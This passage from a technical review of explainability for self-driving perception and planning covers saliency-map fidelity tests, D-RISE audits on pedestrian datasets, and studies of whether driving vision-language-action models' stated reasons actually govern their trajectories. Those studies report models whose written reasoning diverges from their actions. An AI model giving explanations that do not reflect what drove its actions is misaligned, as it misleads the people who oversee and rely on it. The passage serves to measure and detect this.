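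Ribeiro and colleagues earlier argued for explainers partly because of this difficulty. Many of the best models are not interpretable, and a method that works on any model lets users compare them all. Knab and colleagues similarly note that interpretable models may predict less well than neural networks. Sokol and Flach respond to the fidelity objection with the exact tree described above, but their guarantee is too narrow to answer it for driving on real streets.

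An imperfect explanation can still expose a real fault. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a text classifier that distinguished messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. LIME revealed this without reproducing the classifier, and anyone could confirm it by counting the words.

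Rudin's argument also proves less than it seems to, because an explanation can be incomplete without being false. For example, "Hiding the legs reduces the score from 0.9 to 0.2" is an exact statement about the detector and one altered image. Extending it to other images, as the linear model does automatically, makes it unreliable.

Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether anyone checks the explanation before acting on it. If LIME wrongly tells a developer that the van's edge caused a missed detection, the developer loses an hour testing the idea. A passenger or remote operator cannot test it. Rudin's objection is decisive for them, so a vehicle should not present LIME or SHAP scores to them as the reason for its driving.

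Rudin's proposal to use readable models suits the planner better than the perception model. In a modular system, the planner receives named objects with positions and speeds, which is the kind of structured data on which her evidence is strongest. A company could keep a neural network for detecting pedestrians and use readable rules for deciding when to brake. Those rules could then provide the vehicle's explanation for braking, while developers used surrogate explainers only to look for faults in the detector. The readable planner would still have to drive as well as a neural one, and Rudin's examples from criminal justice and electricity grids don't show whether it would.

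## Measuring the fidelity of a perception explanation

To measure the fidelity of a saliency map, an auditor has to find out whether the detector depended on the highlighted pixels. A map that highlights the pedestrian beside a van looks right to almost everyone because people would look there too, but that doesn't show that the detector used those pixels. Nobody has a correct map to compare it with, so the auditor changes the network or the image and checks what happens. A practical order is to randomise the network's weights, delete the highest-ranked pixels, insert them into a blank image, and repeat all three tests with new random seeds.

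### Randomising the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed the first of these tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). The auditor makes a saliency map of an image using the trained network, replaces the learned weights with random numbers, and makes a second map of the same image. The randomised network can't recognise anything, so if the two maps are alike, the map doesn't depend on what the network learned.

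Adebayo and colleagues randomised image classifiers one layer at a time, from the output back to the input, and compared the maps after each step. They used measures such as rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps rank the pixels in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, gave nearly the same map however much of the network they had randomised.

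Two other methods would have fooled anyone who judged their maps by eye. The maps still showed the outline of a bird after several layers had been made random, although their correlation with the original maps had dropped to almost zero once the comparison included whether each pixel counted for or against the answer. Adebayo and colleagues note that an edge detector, a simple filter that traces outlines without a trained model, produces similar pictures. Because an outline of a pedestrian makes a convincing explanation, an auditor should rely on the numbers and include an edge detector for comparison.

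Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, applied the test to three detectors, each with four gradient-based methods, and scored the changes by eye on 15 images. EfficientDet-D0 scored 7 with every method and SSD scored 5, while Faster R-CNN scored 1 or 5 depending on the method. The scores depended more on the detector than on the explanation method, and sensitivity also varied between classes of object. The sample is small, and the paper is inconsistent about whether Faster R-CNN passed, partly because the test has no agreed pass mark. Still, the results are a good reason to test each combination of detector and explanation method separately, on pedestrians, and to repeat the test when the detector changes.

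*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that an explainer can fail the test on some images and tasks but pass it on others. Guided Backpropagation passed when the images contained several objects and only one determined the label. A pass is weak evidence too, because a map can change completely with the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels. The test can rule out some useless explainers, but the auditor needs other tests to find out how good the rest are.

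### Deleting and inserting pixels

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, evaluated maps with a pair of tests that many later papers use. In the deletion test, the auditor removes the pixels that the map ranks highest, for example by painting them black, and runs the network again. The auditor then removes the next group, and so on. If the network depended on those pixels, its response should fall quickly. The deletion area is the area under this curve, divided here by the range of deletion so that it equals the average response:

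deletion area = (1 / *U*) × ∫ *f*(*u*) d*u*, from *u* = 0 to *u* = *U*

Here *f*(*u*) is the response after the auditor deletes a share *u* of the image, and *U* is the largest share deleted. A smaller area is better.

The insertion test starts with a blank or blurred image, restores the highest-ranked pixels first, and plots the model's output score as pixels are restored. The insertion area is the area under that curve, and a higher value is better.

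An invented example with five deletion steps shows how the sum works, and where it can mislead:

| Share deleted | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | Deletion area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong detection, map's order | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.235 |
| Strong detection, random order | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.595 |
| Weak detection, map's order | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.118 |

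For the first row, the auditor adds half of each of the first and last values to the four in between, which gives 1.175, and divides by the five steps. The map does much better than a random order, so it contains information about the detector.

The weak detection loses the same proportion of its response at every step, so its map is just as good. Its area is half as large only because its response started at half the value. Dividing each area by its starting response gives 0.29 for both.

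When the starting response is close to zero, that division turns tiny changes into huge ratios. *Beyond aggregate scores* (2026), a benchmark of networks that check whether a driver's eyes are open, addresses a similar problem with insertion. It rescales each insertion curve by the difference between the responses to the full image and the blank one. If that difference is below 0.05, it treats the result as invalid, and it reports how many cases remain.

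The deletion and insertion tests can favour different explainers. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) found that insertion ranked methods in a different order from deletion and tended to favour broader maps. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) combines the tests by subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area. The single score is convenient for ranking methods, but an auditor who reports only that score hides which test a map did badly on.

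### Explaining one detection with D-RISE

A classifier gives one score for each class, but an object detector returns many boxes, each with a class and a confidence. Hiding part of a pedestrian may shift the box as well as lower the confidence. Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, introduced D-RISE to deal with this. It needs only the detector's inputs and outputs, and works as follows:

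1. The auditor picks the detection to explain, such as the box around the pedestrian.
2. The program makes thousands of random masks. Each starts as a coarse grid, often with half of its cells hidden, which the program enlarges to the size of the image, blurring and shifting the cell boundaries.
3. It runs the detector on every masked image and calculates how well the original detection survived.
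4. It averages the masks, giving more weight to those under which the detection survived well.

A simplified version of the response in step 3 multiplies two numbers:

response = overlap with the original box × confidence

The overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If the detector returns several person boxes, the best match counts. A box with an overlap of 0.8 and a confidence of 0.6 scores 0.48, while a more confident box in the wrong place, with an overlap of 0.3 and a confidence of 0.95, scores only 0.285. The original D-RISE also compares all the class probabilities and, if the detector provides one, uses a separate score for whether the box contains any object.

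With *N* masks and a probability *p* that a cell is visible, the value of a pixel is:

value = Σ (response × mask at that pixel) / (*N* × *p*)

A pixel's value is roughly the average response when that pixel is visible. For the half-hidden pedestrian in the previous section, the detector scored 0.9 with the torso and legs both visible, 0.2 with only one of them and 0.1 with neither. The torso and legs therefore each get 0.55, the average of 0.9 and 0.2. A patch of road that has no effect on the detector gets 0.35, the average over all four combinations. A reader could easily mistake that 0.35 for a contribution, but only the differences between regions are meaningful. As with a surrogate's coefficients, those differences don't show that the detector needs both parts.

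Like other masking methods, D-RISE is slow. Petsiuk and colleagues report that, with 5,000 masks on a data-centre graphics card, it took about 70 seconds per image for the detector YOLOv3 and 170 seconds for Faster R-CNN.

Trying new seeds matters here, as it does for LIME. With 2,000 masks and half the cells visible, each value averages about 1,000 detector runs. If the response has a standard deviation of 0.3, the random error is about 0.01, so two regions whose values differ by that much could swap ranks on the next run. The auditor should report how much the maps and the deletion areas vary between seeds. Small variation doesn't show that the map is right. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) notes that the tests themselves also need to give consistent results, but that consistency doesn't guarantee they measure the right thing.

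### An audit on two pedestrian datasets

Florez-Zela (2026), in *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift*, tested D-RISE on pedestrians recorded from moving cars in two datasets, PIE and JAAD. The detector, unchanged throughout, was YOLOv8s, a small, fast network trained on everyday photographs.

Florez-Zela sampled 6,000 marked pedestrians from each dataset, kept those the detector found, and divided them into three confidence groups before making any maps. The audit used 100 detections from each group, or 300 per dataset. For each detection, Florez-Zela cut out an area about three times as wide and high as the pedestrian's box and ran D-RISE on it with 2,000 masks under each of five seeds. The maps alone required six million detector runs, or about 17 hours at 10 ms each. The deletion test then blanked out the highest-ranked pixels in 25 steps.

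In the results below, "strength" is the response on the cut-out before any deletion. The last column is a rough check obtained by dividing one average by the other:

| Dataset | Confidence group | Deletion area | Strength | Area ÷ strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIE | Low | 0.083 | 0.338 | 0.25 |
| PIE | Middle | 0.125 | 0.577 | 0.22 |
| PIE | High | 0.200 | 0.742 | 0.27 |
| JAAD | Low | 0.039 | 0.229 | 0.17 |
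| JAAD | Middle | 0.063 | 0.434 | 0.15 |
| JAAD | High | 0.161 | 0.742 | 0.22 |

A strong detection tends to have a larger deletion area because it starts with a higher response, so deletion areas alone can make D-RISE appear to explain confident detections worst. Across individual detections, the rank correlation between area and strength was 0.70 in PIE and 0.82 in JAAD. Dividing area by strength removes most of the apparent effect in PIE, where the values for less and more confident detections change from 0.083 and 0.200 to 0.25 and 0.27. In JAAD, a moderate difference remains after the division (0.17 against 0.22).

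The two high-confidence groups have the same average strength, 0.742, yet PIE's deletion area is larger by 0.039. Florez-Zela examined this difference more carefully by comparing only detections of similar strength:

| Strength | Detections, PIE / JAAD | PIE's area minus JAAD's | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 30 / 76 | 0.005 | No |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 47 / 40 | 0.034 | Yes |
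| 0.4 to 0.6 | 69 / 61 | 0.043 | Yes |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 122 / 81 | 0.048 | Yes |
| 0.8 to 1 | 32 / 42 | 0.011 | No |

In the 0.6 to 0.8 band, the average starting response was about 0.71, so a gap of 0.048 means that about 7% more of the original response remained after deletion in PIE, on average. In a random pair of detections from this band, one from each dataset, the PIE detection would have the larger area about 70% of the time.

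D-RISE may be less faithful on PIE, or the detector may use more widely spread evidence there, in which case the response wouldn't drop sharply after a few deletions even if the map were perfect. Comparing each curve with one from a random deletion order would help distinguish these possibilities. Florez-Zela instead compared D-RISE with EigenCAM, which maps the dominant pattern in one of the detector's internal layers without targeting a particular class. EigenCAM did much worse, with an average deletion area of 0.350 against 0.112 for D-RISE. Its areas also rose with detection strength, so the problem probably lies in the deletion test and will affect other explainers too.

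This single-author preprint covers one detector, and its description of the deletion test is inconsistent. The text gives 50% as the largest share deleted, while the table of settings gives 30%. In the invented example above, stopping at 30% would raise the strong detection's area from 0.235 to 0.35. The comparison between the two datasets is still valid if the audit treated both alike, but readers cannot safely compare its areas with those from another study.

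Using cut-outs can also distort the score, because the detector may respond much more weakly to a pedestrian in the cut-out than it did in the full image. If the response is zero, the deletion area is also zero, and a map that explains nothing gets the best possible score.

*The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026) tested the fidelity of Grad-CAM maps for networks that detect faked videos, with a measure designed to avoid the distortion that occurs when scores are near their limits. Across 20 methods of making fakes, fidelity rose with how well the detector recognised the fakes, with a correlation of 0.94. Where the detector performed badly, Grad-CAM's importance scores were unrelated to the effect of removing a region. If the same holds for pedestrian detection, maps would be least reliable for the kinds of pedestrian that a detector handles worst.

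### Why the tests disagree

*The object, the context and the box.* Many papers report the pointing game, in which a map scores a hit if its brightest point lies inside the object that a person has outlined. On this test, Petsiuk and colleagues found a wide gap between D-RISE and plain gradients when they explained YOLOv3's detections:

| Method | Pointing game, boxes | Deletion area | Insertion area |
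|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 73% | 0.046 | 0.456 |
| Grad-CAM | 52% | 0.076 | 0.405 |
| D-RISE | 97% | 0.044 | 0.562 |

D-RISE and the plain gradient score almost the same on the deletion metric. The pointing game assumes that the detector uses only the object, so it measures plausibility. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) also classes the pointing game as a test of how well a map matches what people have marked.

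Petsiuk and colleagues demonstrated the problem by training a detector on photographs with a dot added at the corner of every box containing a fire hydrant. The detector learned to use the dot, and a dot placed on empty background could make it report a hydrant. D-RISE correctly highlighted the dot, but the pointing game would count that answer as a miss when the dot lies outside a real hydrant. A company could add a similar false clue beside pedestrians in training photographs and check whether its explainer highlights the clue, although it would have to train a separate detector for this test.

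*Unnatural images.* Deletion shares a weakness with LIME, since the detector may respond to the fill as well as to the loss of what it covers. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) measured how much the choice of fill matters for a network that classifies breast scans. With an extreme black fill, Grad-CAM's deletion area was 0.347 and a random order's was 0.355, so Grad-CAM looked barely better than random. When the fill was the darkest value found in the scan, Grad-CAM's area was 0.323 and the random order's was 0.476.

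Poolpol and colleagues prefer to remove patches inside the network's calculation, which widened the gap further, to 0.336 against 0.512. This works for transformers, which process an image as separate patches, but it doesn't transfer directly to a convolutional detector. The study covered one medical task with 116 test scans and a network that was right only 57% of the time. Even so, it shows that an auditor who tries a single fill colour can reach the wrong conclusion about an explainer.

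*OccAM's Laser* (2022) describes a method that hides lidar points and scores how each one affects the class and position of a detected object. Removing points leaves gaps, which may be less unusual as input to a detector than blacked-out pixels. But nearby objects normally return more points than distant ones, so removing some of a pedestrian's points could make a close person resemble a distant one, and an auditor would need to test for this too.

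A test called ROAR (remove and retrain) is meant to avoid the problem of unnatural images. The tester deletes the pixels the explainer ranks as most important from all the training images, trains a new network on what remains, and measures how much accuracy falls. The new network has learned from images with missing pixels, so such images are familiar to it. But it might also learn to recognise pedestrians from their shoes after losing their torsos, even if the original network in the car can't. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) also notes that ROAR judges an explainer as a whole and can't assess an individual map, which a crash investigator would need to do.

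*Different claims.* Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that tests often disagree because they examine different claims about the model. They reconstruct eight measures and sort them into three groups:

- Correspondence tests whether the scores predict how much the output changes.
- Dependence tests whether the output falls when the important parts are gone.
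- Retained support tests whether the important parts are enough to preserve the output.

An explanation of the half-hidden pedestrian's detection can do well on one measure and badly on another. Suppose a map highlights only the torso. Hiding the torso drops the detector's score from 0.9 to 0.2, so the explanation does well on dependence. Showing only the torso also gives 0.2, so it does badly on retained support. Both results are correct, because the detector needs the torso to reach 0.9 but can't reach it from the torso alone.

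Shanklin and colleagues argue that the purpose of an explanation should determine which test is used. Their example is the notice an American lender must send when it refuses credit, but the same reasoning applies to perception. A developer needs a test of dependence to learn whether a bin in front of someone's legs could cause a missed detection, and a test of retained support to learn whether a visible head and shoulders are enough for a detection.

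Some of the disagreement comes from noise in the measures themselves. Tomsett and colleagues tested whether a measure ranks explainers in the same order from one image to the next, using a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. They found that measures could be unreliable on individual saliency maps and that different measures did not capture the same thing. Results also depended on whether pixels were replaced with an average colour or with random colours. The experiments used one network and images 32 pixels square, so the size of the problem on a car's cameras is unknown. An auditor can calculate the same statistic on driving images before ranking explainers.

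### Explaining a pedestrian the detector missed

Florez-Zela's audit covers only pedestrians whom the detector found. The first step excluded 27% of the sampled pedestrians in PIE and 21% in JAAD because no detection matched them closely enough, even though the detector was set to report boxes with confidence as low as 0.001. A safety engineer would most want explanations for these cases, but there is no matching detection to explain.

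If the detector in the late-braking example handles ten images a second and misses the pedestrian for the whole 0.8 seconds, it misses the pedestrian in eight images. A developer can draw the missing box by hand and use it as the target for D-RISE. The response then measures how near the detector's closest box comes to the drawn one. According to Petsiuk and colleagues, gradient-based methods can't do this because they have no output to start from.

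In one example from Petsiuk and colleagues, a detector missed a backpack, but the map highlighted its straps. They suggest that in such cases the network probably recognised useful features and lost the object later, for instance in the step that discards overlapping boxes. If the map highlights nothing relevant, the network may never have learned the necessary features. These readings are plausible but based on a few pictures, so a developer should check them. It takes minutes to switch off the step that discards overlapping boxes and look for the missing box.

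The map can also suggest which parts of the image hindered detection. In the two-region example, the average response over all masks was 0.35. A value of 0.25 for the edge of the van would mean that the detector responded better, on average, with the edge hidden. But if the detector produces no box near the pedestrian under any mask, every response is zero and the map is blank.

Sometimes the developer can do without a map and compare the eighth image with the ninth, in which the detector first detects the pedestrian. The developer can brighten the eighth image, move the pedestrian slightly away from the van or remove a shadow, and see which change produces a detection. Using recorded scenes that differ in the same ways would avoid the side effects of retouching.

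### What a fidelity report should contain

A safety case that uses saliency maps as evidence needs a report that another engineer could repeat and challenge. For a pedestrian detector, it should cover at least the following:

| Part of the report | What to state |
|---|---|
| Claim | What the map is supposed to show, such as "hiding this region would lower the pedestrian score", and which decisions relied on it |
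| Set-up | Versions of the detector and explainer, number of masks, seeds, size of any cut-out, fill colours and largest share deleted |
| Randomisation | Similarity of the maps before and after, measured on pedestrians with this detector |
| Deletion and insertion | Full curves for at least two fills, beside a random order and an edge detector, with areas before and after dividing by the starting response |
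| Variation | Spread between seeds and between images |
| Difficult cases | Separate results for half-hidden, distant and poorly lit pedestrians, compared at similar detection strength, with the number in each group |
| Places | Separate results for each city or type of road where the vehicle will drive |
| Missed pedestrians | How many the detector missed, how many of those had a usable map, and how developers investigated the rest |

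The results are separate for each place because PIE and JAAD differ. Florez-Zela recommends checking explanations in each setting before using them for debugging, monitoring or a safety case, and warns against treating the gaps in deletion area as safety margins.

There is no accepted threshold for the area under the deletion curve that separates a good saliency map from a bad one. *Beyond aggregate scores* uses fidelity to diagnose models but not as a pass-or-fail criterion, and a safety case could sensibly do the same. A faithful map isn't necessarily useful, so the report should also list the faults that developers found using the maps and then confirmed by other means. Fel's doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability* (2024), reports that saliency maps were enough for people to identify biases in simple settings but gave them little help in complex ones.

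For the street with the parked van, the main evidence would be how often the detector finds half-hidden people in recorded and staged scenes. The saliency map would appear in the safety case as the reason engineers collected those scenes.

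## Testing whether a vehicle's stated reasons determine its driving

A driving vision-language-action (VLA) model might write "Yield to the pedestrian emerging from behind the parked van" and then brake. To find out whether the sentence affected the braking, an auditor can replace it with a different one, keep the camera images the same and see whether the car still brakes. Researchers have typically compared the model's sentence with one a person wrote about the same scene, which is easier.

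### What a match with a person's words shows

Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018) introduced BDD-X (Berkeley DeepDrive eXplanation), a widely used collection of written driving explanations, in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*. They hired online workers who knew American driving rules and asked them to imagine being driving instructors. The workers watched 6,984 dashcam videos, more than 77 hours of people driving, and wrote down what each driver did and why. One entry pairs "The car slows down" with "because it is about to merge with the busy highway". *X-Blocks* (2026), an analysis of the language in 16,392 of these explanations, still describes BDD-X as a benchmark for explainable vehicles.

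The simplest text-similarity scores count the words or short phrases that a model's sentence shares with the reference. If the reference is "The car slows down because a pedestrian is crossing", the sentence "The car slows down because a cyclist is crossing" scores high because eight of its nine words match, even though it gives the wrong cause. "Braking for someone on foot in the road" scores low because it shares only the word "the", although its cause is correct.

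A score that compares meanings would fix this, but it would still measure plausibility. The reference describes what an observer thought about a human driver, so it contains no information about the model's computation. If the car slowed only for the vehicle ahead, a sentence about the pedestrian would still match the reference.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge this, calling the workers' sentences rationalisations and noting that nobody can obtain a human account of what a vehicle's controller was "thinking". They tried to tie their model's sentences to its driving by making the network that generated the text attend to the same image regions as the network that controlled the car. This generally brought the text closer to the workers' sentences, which again improved its plausibility.

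### The replacement test

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, ran the replacement test on four driving VLAs at KAIST, a South Korean university. They took these steps for each scene:

1. They let the model write its reasoning and plan a trajectory as usual.
2. They edited the reasoning and fed it back in place of the original. The images, the car's recent motion and the random seed stayed the same.
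3. They let the model plan a new trajectory and measured its distance from the first.
4. They repeated steps 2 and 3 with a harmless paraphrase and subtracted the result.
5. They blanked the camera images and measured that change too, as a scale for the others.

The distance is the average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance in metres between corresponding points of two trajectories:

effect of an edit = ADE(edited, original) − ADE(paraphrased, original)

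The subtraction is necessary because a model may react to any change of wording. If rewording the sentence about the pedestrian without changing its meaning moves the path by 0.2 m, and reversing the meaning moves it by 0.8 m, the change in meaning accounts for 0.6 m.

There were five kinds of edit. "Reverse" used another language model to rewrite the decision, for example turning "nudge right" into "nudge left". "Negate" used a fixed template, such as a statement that the path is clear and the car should keep its speed. "Swap" inserted a decision sentence from another scene. "Filler" replaced the text with the same number of meaningless tokens, and "delete" removed it.

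Manalu and colleagues used 349 recorded driving events from NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-AV dataset and 799 scenes from another dataset, DriveLM. These are the average effects in metres:

| Model and dataset | Reverse | Negate | Swap | Filler | Delete | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.639 | 0.600 | 0.475 | 0.098 | 0.005 | 3.28 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.483 | 0.101 | 0.070 | 0.027 | 0.219 | 3.24 |
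| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.261 | 0.037 | 0.112 | 0.440 | 0.667 | 2.58 |
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.196 | 0.016 | 0.012 | 0.393 | 0.450 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | −0.018 | 0.107 | 0.022 | 0.194 | 0.178 | 2.41 |

Reversing the decision had the largest effect on Alpamayo-1.5, just over 19% of the effect of blanking its cameras. Deleting its text changed the path hardly more than paraphrasing it did. False text can therefore change this model's path, but the model plans much the same path without text, presumably because the images already contain the necessary information.

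AutoVLA and ORION showed the opposite pattern. Replacing their reasoning with filler or deleting it moved their paths by about 16% of the camera effect on average, while the three edits that changed its meaning moved them by about 3%. AutoVLA writes its reasoning and trajectory as one sequence and was trained to plan after sensible text. It may therefore react to an empty or meaningless passage because the input is unfamiliar, much as a detector may react to a black patch on an image. ORION passes a single internal summary to a separate planner, and reversing ORION's stated decision had no more effect than a paraphrase.

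The two Alpamayo models differ only in their final training, according to Manalu and colleagues. The released version of Alpamayo-R1 that they tested had learned only by imitating examples, without the reinforcement learning that NVIDIA's paper describes. Alpamayo-1.5 had also gone through reinforcement learning. "Negate" and "swap" moved Alpamayo-1.5's path six or seven times as far as Alpamayo-R1's, so reinforcement learning may have strengthened the link between stated reasons and driving. This comparison covers only one pair of models and would be worth repeating on others.

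### What a 19% effect can mean

Blanking the cameras doesn't produce the largest possible change, because the model still has the car's recent motion and can use it to keep driving much as before. The 19% therefore doesn't measure what share of the driving the text determines.

It would be better to compare the measured change with the change expected from a model that followed its text completely. In the running example, changing "yield" to "keep speed" would cancel the braking, and over Alpamayo's 6.4 seconds of planned driving the two paths would be about 25 m apart on average. Changing "nudge left" to "nudge right", with each nudge half a metre, would never put the paths more than a metre apart. An average of 0.639 m could therefore combine a nearly complete response to nudges with a weak response to braking. The reversed text moved the last point of Alpamayo-1.5's path by 2.1 m on average,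 which is more than small nudges would explain, so some edits must have changed the planned speed or caused a larger manoeuvre. A developer who repeats the test should report braking for pedestrians separately.

A safe model should brake for a visible pedestrian even if someone inserts text denying that the pedestrian is there, so a weak response to edited text isn't necessarily a fault in the driving. The test may also underestimate how much the text matters in normal use, because edited text contradicts the images while the model's own text usually agrees with them. The text could have more influence when the images are ambiguous, as when only a pedestrian's head shows above a parked car. Average results can't show whether it does, but a team could run the test on such scenes alone.

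The edits also don't test the stated reason. All three that change the meaning target the decision, and none changes only the reason, for example from "stop for the pedestrian" to "stop for the red light". Even if the model had responded fully to these edits, that would show only that its path follows the stated decision. The model might have written "stop" because of the vehicle ahead and added the pedestrian because mentions of pedestrians often follow "stop" in its training data.

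### Left, right and the size of a nudge

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether each model's unedited text matched its trajectory. They took the scenes where the text specified left or right and noted which side the trajectory ended on. ORION had too few such scenes to judge.

| Model and dataset | Paths that ended on the stated side |
|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 (93%) |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 (89%) |
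| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 (49%) |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 (46%) |

Both Alpamayo models performed no better than chance. The median endpoints after "left" and "right" were only 0.01 m apart for Alpamayo-1.5, compared with 7.06 m for AutoVLA on DriveLM.

But the trajectory's last point is a poor place to measure a small nudge. A car that moves half a metre to the right to pass a stopped truck may then return to the middle of its lane. At 50 km/h, Alpamayo's trajectory ends 89 m ahead, where the truck may be well behind the car. A curve in the road also shifts the endpoint. If the curve has a radius of 1 km, the endpoint moves about 4 m sideways over 89 m, eight times as far as the nudge, and Manalu and colleagues describe no correction for this. A model that ignored its own text would produce a gap near zero, but so would one that nudged correctly and then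 returned to the middle of its lane.

AutoVLA probably had an easier task. A 7 m gap suggests that its text was mostly about turns or lane changes, which are still visible at the end of the path. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, such as to turn left, which the text and the path can both follow without either affecting the other. That would explain why AutoVLA almost always goes where its text indicates but hardly responds when someone changes the text's meaning.

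A fairer test would measure the car's largest sideways shift from the centre of its lane while it passes the obstacle. Until someone does this, the Alpamayo result is good evidence that "left" or "right" in the text doesn't predict where the car will be six seconds later, but weaker evidence that the car ignores the nudges it says it will make.

### Removing the object named in the reason

To test the reason itself, Manalu and colleagues removed the object a model had named, such as a stopped truck, from every camera image. The model then wrote new reasoning and planned a new path. The editing program also removed shadows and reflections. Five people who rated sample images gave it 4.61 out of 5, well above two alternatives. The researchers discarded scenes with visible traces of the object, such as the red glow of a missing vehicle's tail lights. This left 157 objects for Alpamayo-1.5, 164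 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

None of the new texts treated the removed object as still present, so the stated reasons depend on the images, at least in which objects they mention. But the new path did not always match the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck on the left. With the object gone, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but the path stayed about the same. Manalu and colleagues don't report how often the path and text failed to match.

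In the running example, the test would measure how much the braking changes after someone edits the pedestrian out of the image. If the model's stated reason for braking is the pedestrian, but it brakes just as hard after the edit, that reason was probably wrong, however well the text matches the scene. This conclusion doesn't hold if the vehicle ahead also calls for braking.

### Causal answers and trajectories in 13 models

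*CausalDriveBench* tests whether a model that correctly answers questions about cause and effect also drives in line with those answers. A typical question is whether the car would still have gone ahead if the green light had been red. Most of the 7,285 questions are yes-or-no, and guessing would score 45.8%. An AI model drafted a map of causes for each scene, and human reviewers corrected 46% of these maps. A later check of 365 questions found three errors in the answer key.

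The benchmark covers ten driving VLAs and three general vision-language models. The trajectory error below is the ADE from the path that the human driver took over the next three seconds:

| Model | Correct causal answers | Trajectory error |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Reason-2 (general) | 70.6% | 1.79 m |
| ImpromptuVLA | 69.3% | 1.27 m |
| ORION | 57.3% | 8.10 m |
| UniDrive-VLA | 54.9% | 0.68 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 36.9% | 1.31 m |

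Cosmos-Reason-2 had the best score of all 13 models, and four models, including Alpamayo-1.5, did worse than guessing. Some of those low scores reflect answer format as well as reasoning, because answers the scoring program couldn't read counted as wrong. ORION, for instance, got every multiple-choice question wrong, apparently because it didn't answer with a letter.

Across the 13 models, the correlation between causal answers and trajectory error was −0.1. With so few models, the true value could be between about −0.6 and 0.5, so a moderate link is still possible. Because the correlation compares different models, it can't show whether any one model's path depends on what that model writes.

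A second task tests that question more directly. The models had to plan a path for each of 1,000 imagined changes to a scene, such as a light turning red, described in words while the cameras still showed the original scene. ORION's path stayed nearly the same in 98.7% of cases and Alpamayo-1.5's in 34%. Alpamayo-1.5 adapted its path well in only 16.8%. It may be sensible for a model to rely on its cameras over a sentence that contradicts them, so these figures measure how well the models respond to hypotheticals more than how safely they drive.

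### Why two studies disagree about Alpamayo-1.5

*CausalDriveBench* also includes a replacement test, and its result conflicts with the one from KAIST. In a scene where the car accelerates through a green light, *CausalDriveBench* replaced Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning with five texts that called for incompatible actions: caution, emergency braking, acceleration, a left turn and a right turn. The model's path did not visibly change in response to any of them. The paper concludes that the trajectory depends on the images and the car's recent motion but never on the reasoning.

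"Never" goes too far for a test on one scene. The KAIST averages come from many scenes and three random seeds, and an average effect of 0.639 m is compatible with no effect at all in some of them. There are other differences:

- The single scene came from nuScenes, while KAIST used the dataset that provides Alpamayo's usual input format.
- KAIST edited sentences that the model had written for the scene. The five inserted texts described events that the cameras contradicted, such as a red light where the images showed a green one, and the model may discount text of that kind.
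- KAIST measured distances in metres. The other researchers compared curves on a plot covering tens of metres of road, where a shift of half a metre is easy to miss.

The most puzzling result of the single-scene test is that Alpamayo-1.5's paths stayed close together even when the researchers hid both the images and the recent motion, leaving the text as the only information about the scene. The text may have no influence at all, or the inserted text may never have reached the part of the model that plans the path. Manalu and colleagues describe a control for their own method, in which they put the model's unedited text back through the same route. Their result is the better guide to Alpamayo-1.5's usual behaviour. In both tests, the images mattered far more than the text.

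### Pinocchio's five checks

The replacement test is impractical to run on every training example, so a team led by Stanford University, with an author at NVIDIA, built something cheaper. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, trained a critic called Pinocchio, a model that reads another model's reasoning and looks for contradictions. The driving model has to write a description of the scene, a justification and a manoeuvre before it plans the trajectory. Pinocchio then checks five pairs:

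| Pair | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Images and description | The description includes a pedestrian who isn't there |
| Description and justification | The description has a pedestrian crossing, but the justification cites a red light |
| Justification and manoeuvre | The justification is that the pedestrian has priority, but the manoeuvre is "keep speed" |
| Manoeuvre and trajectory | The manoeuvre is "yield", but the path doesn't slow |
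| Justification and trajectory | The justification calls for stopping before the pedestrian, but the path only slows a little |

The last check catches paths that satisfy a vague label such as "yield" without doing what the justification requires.

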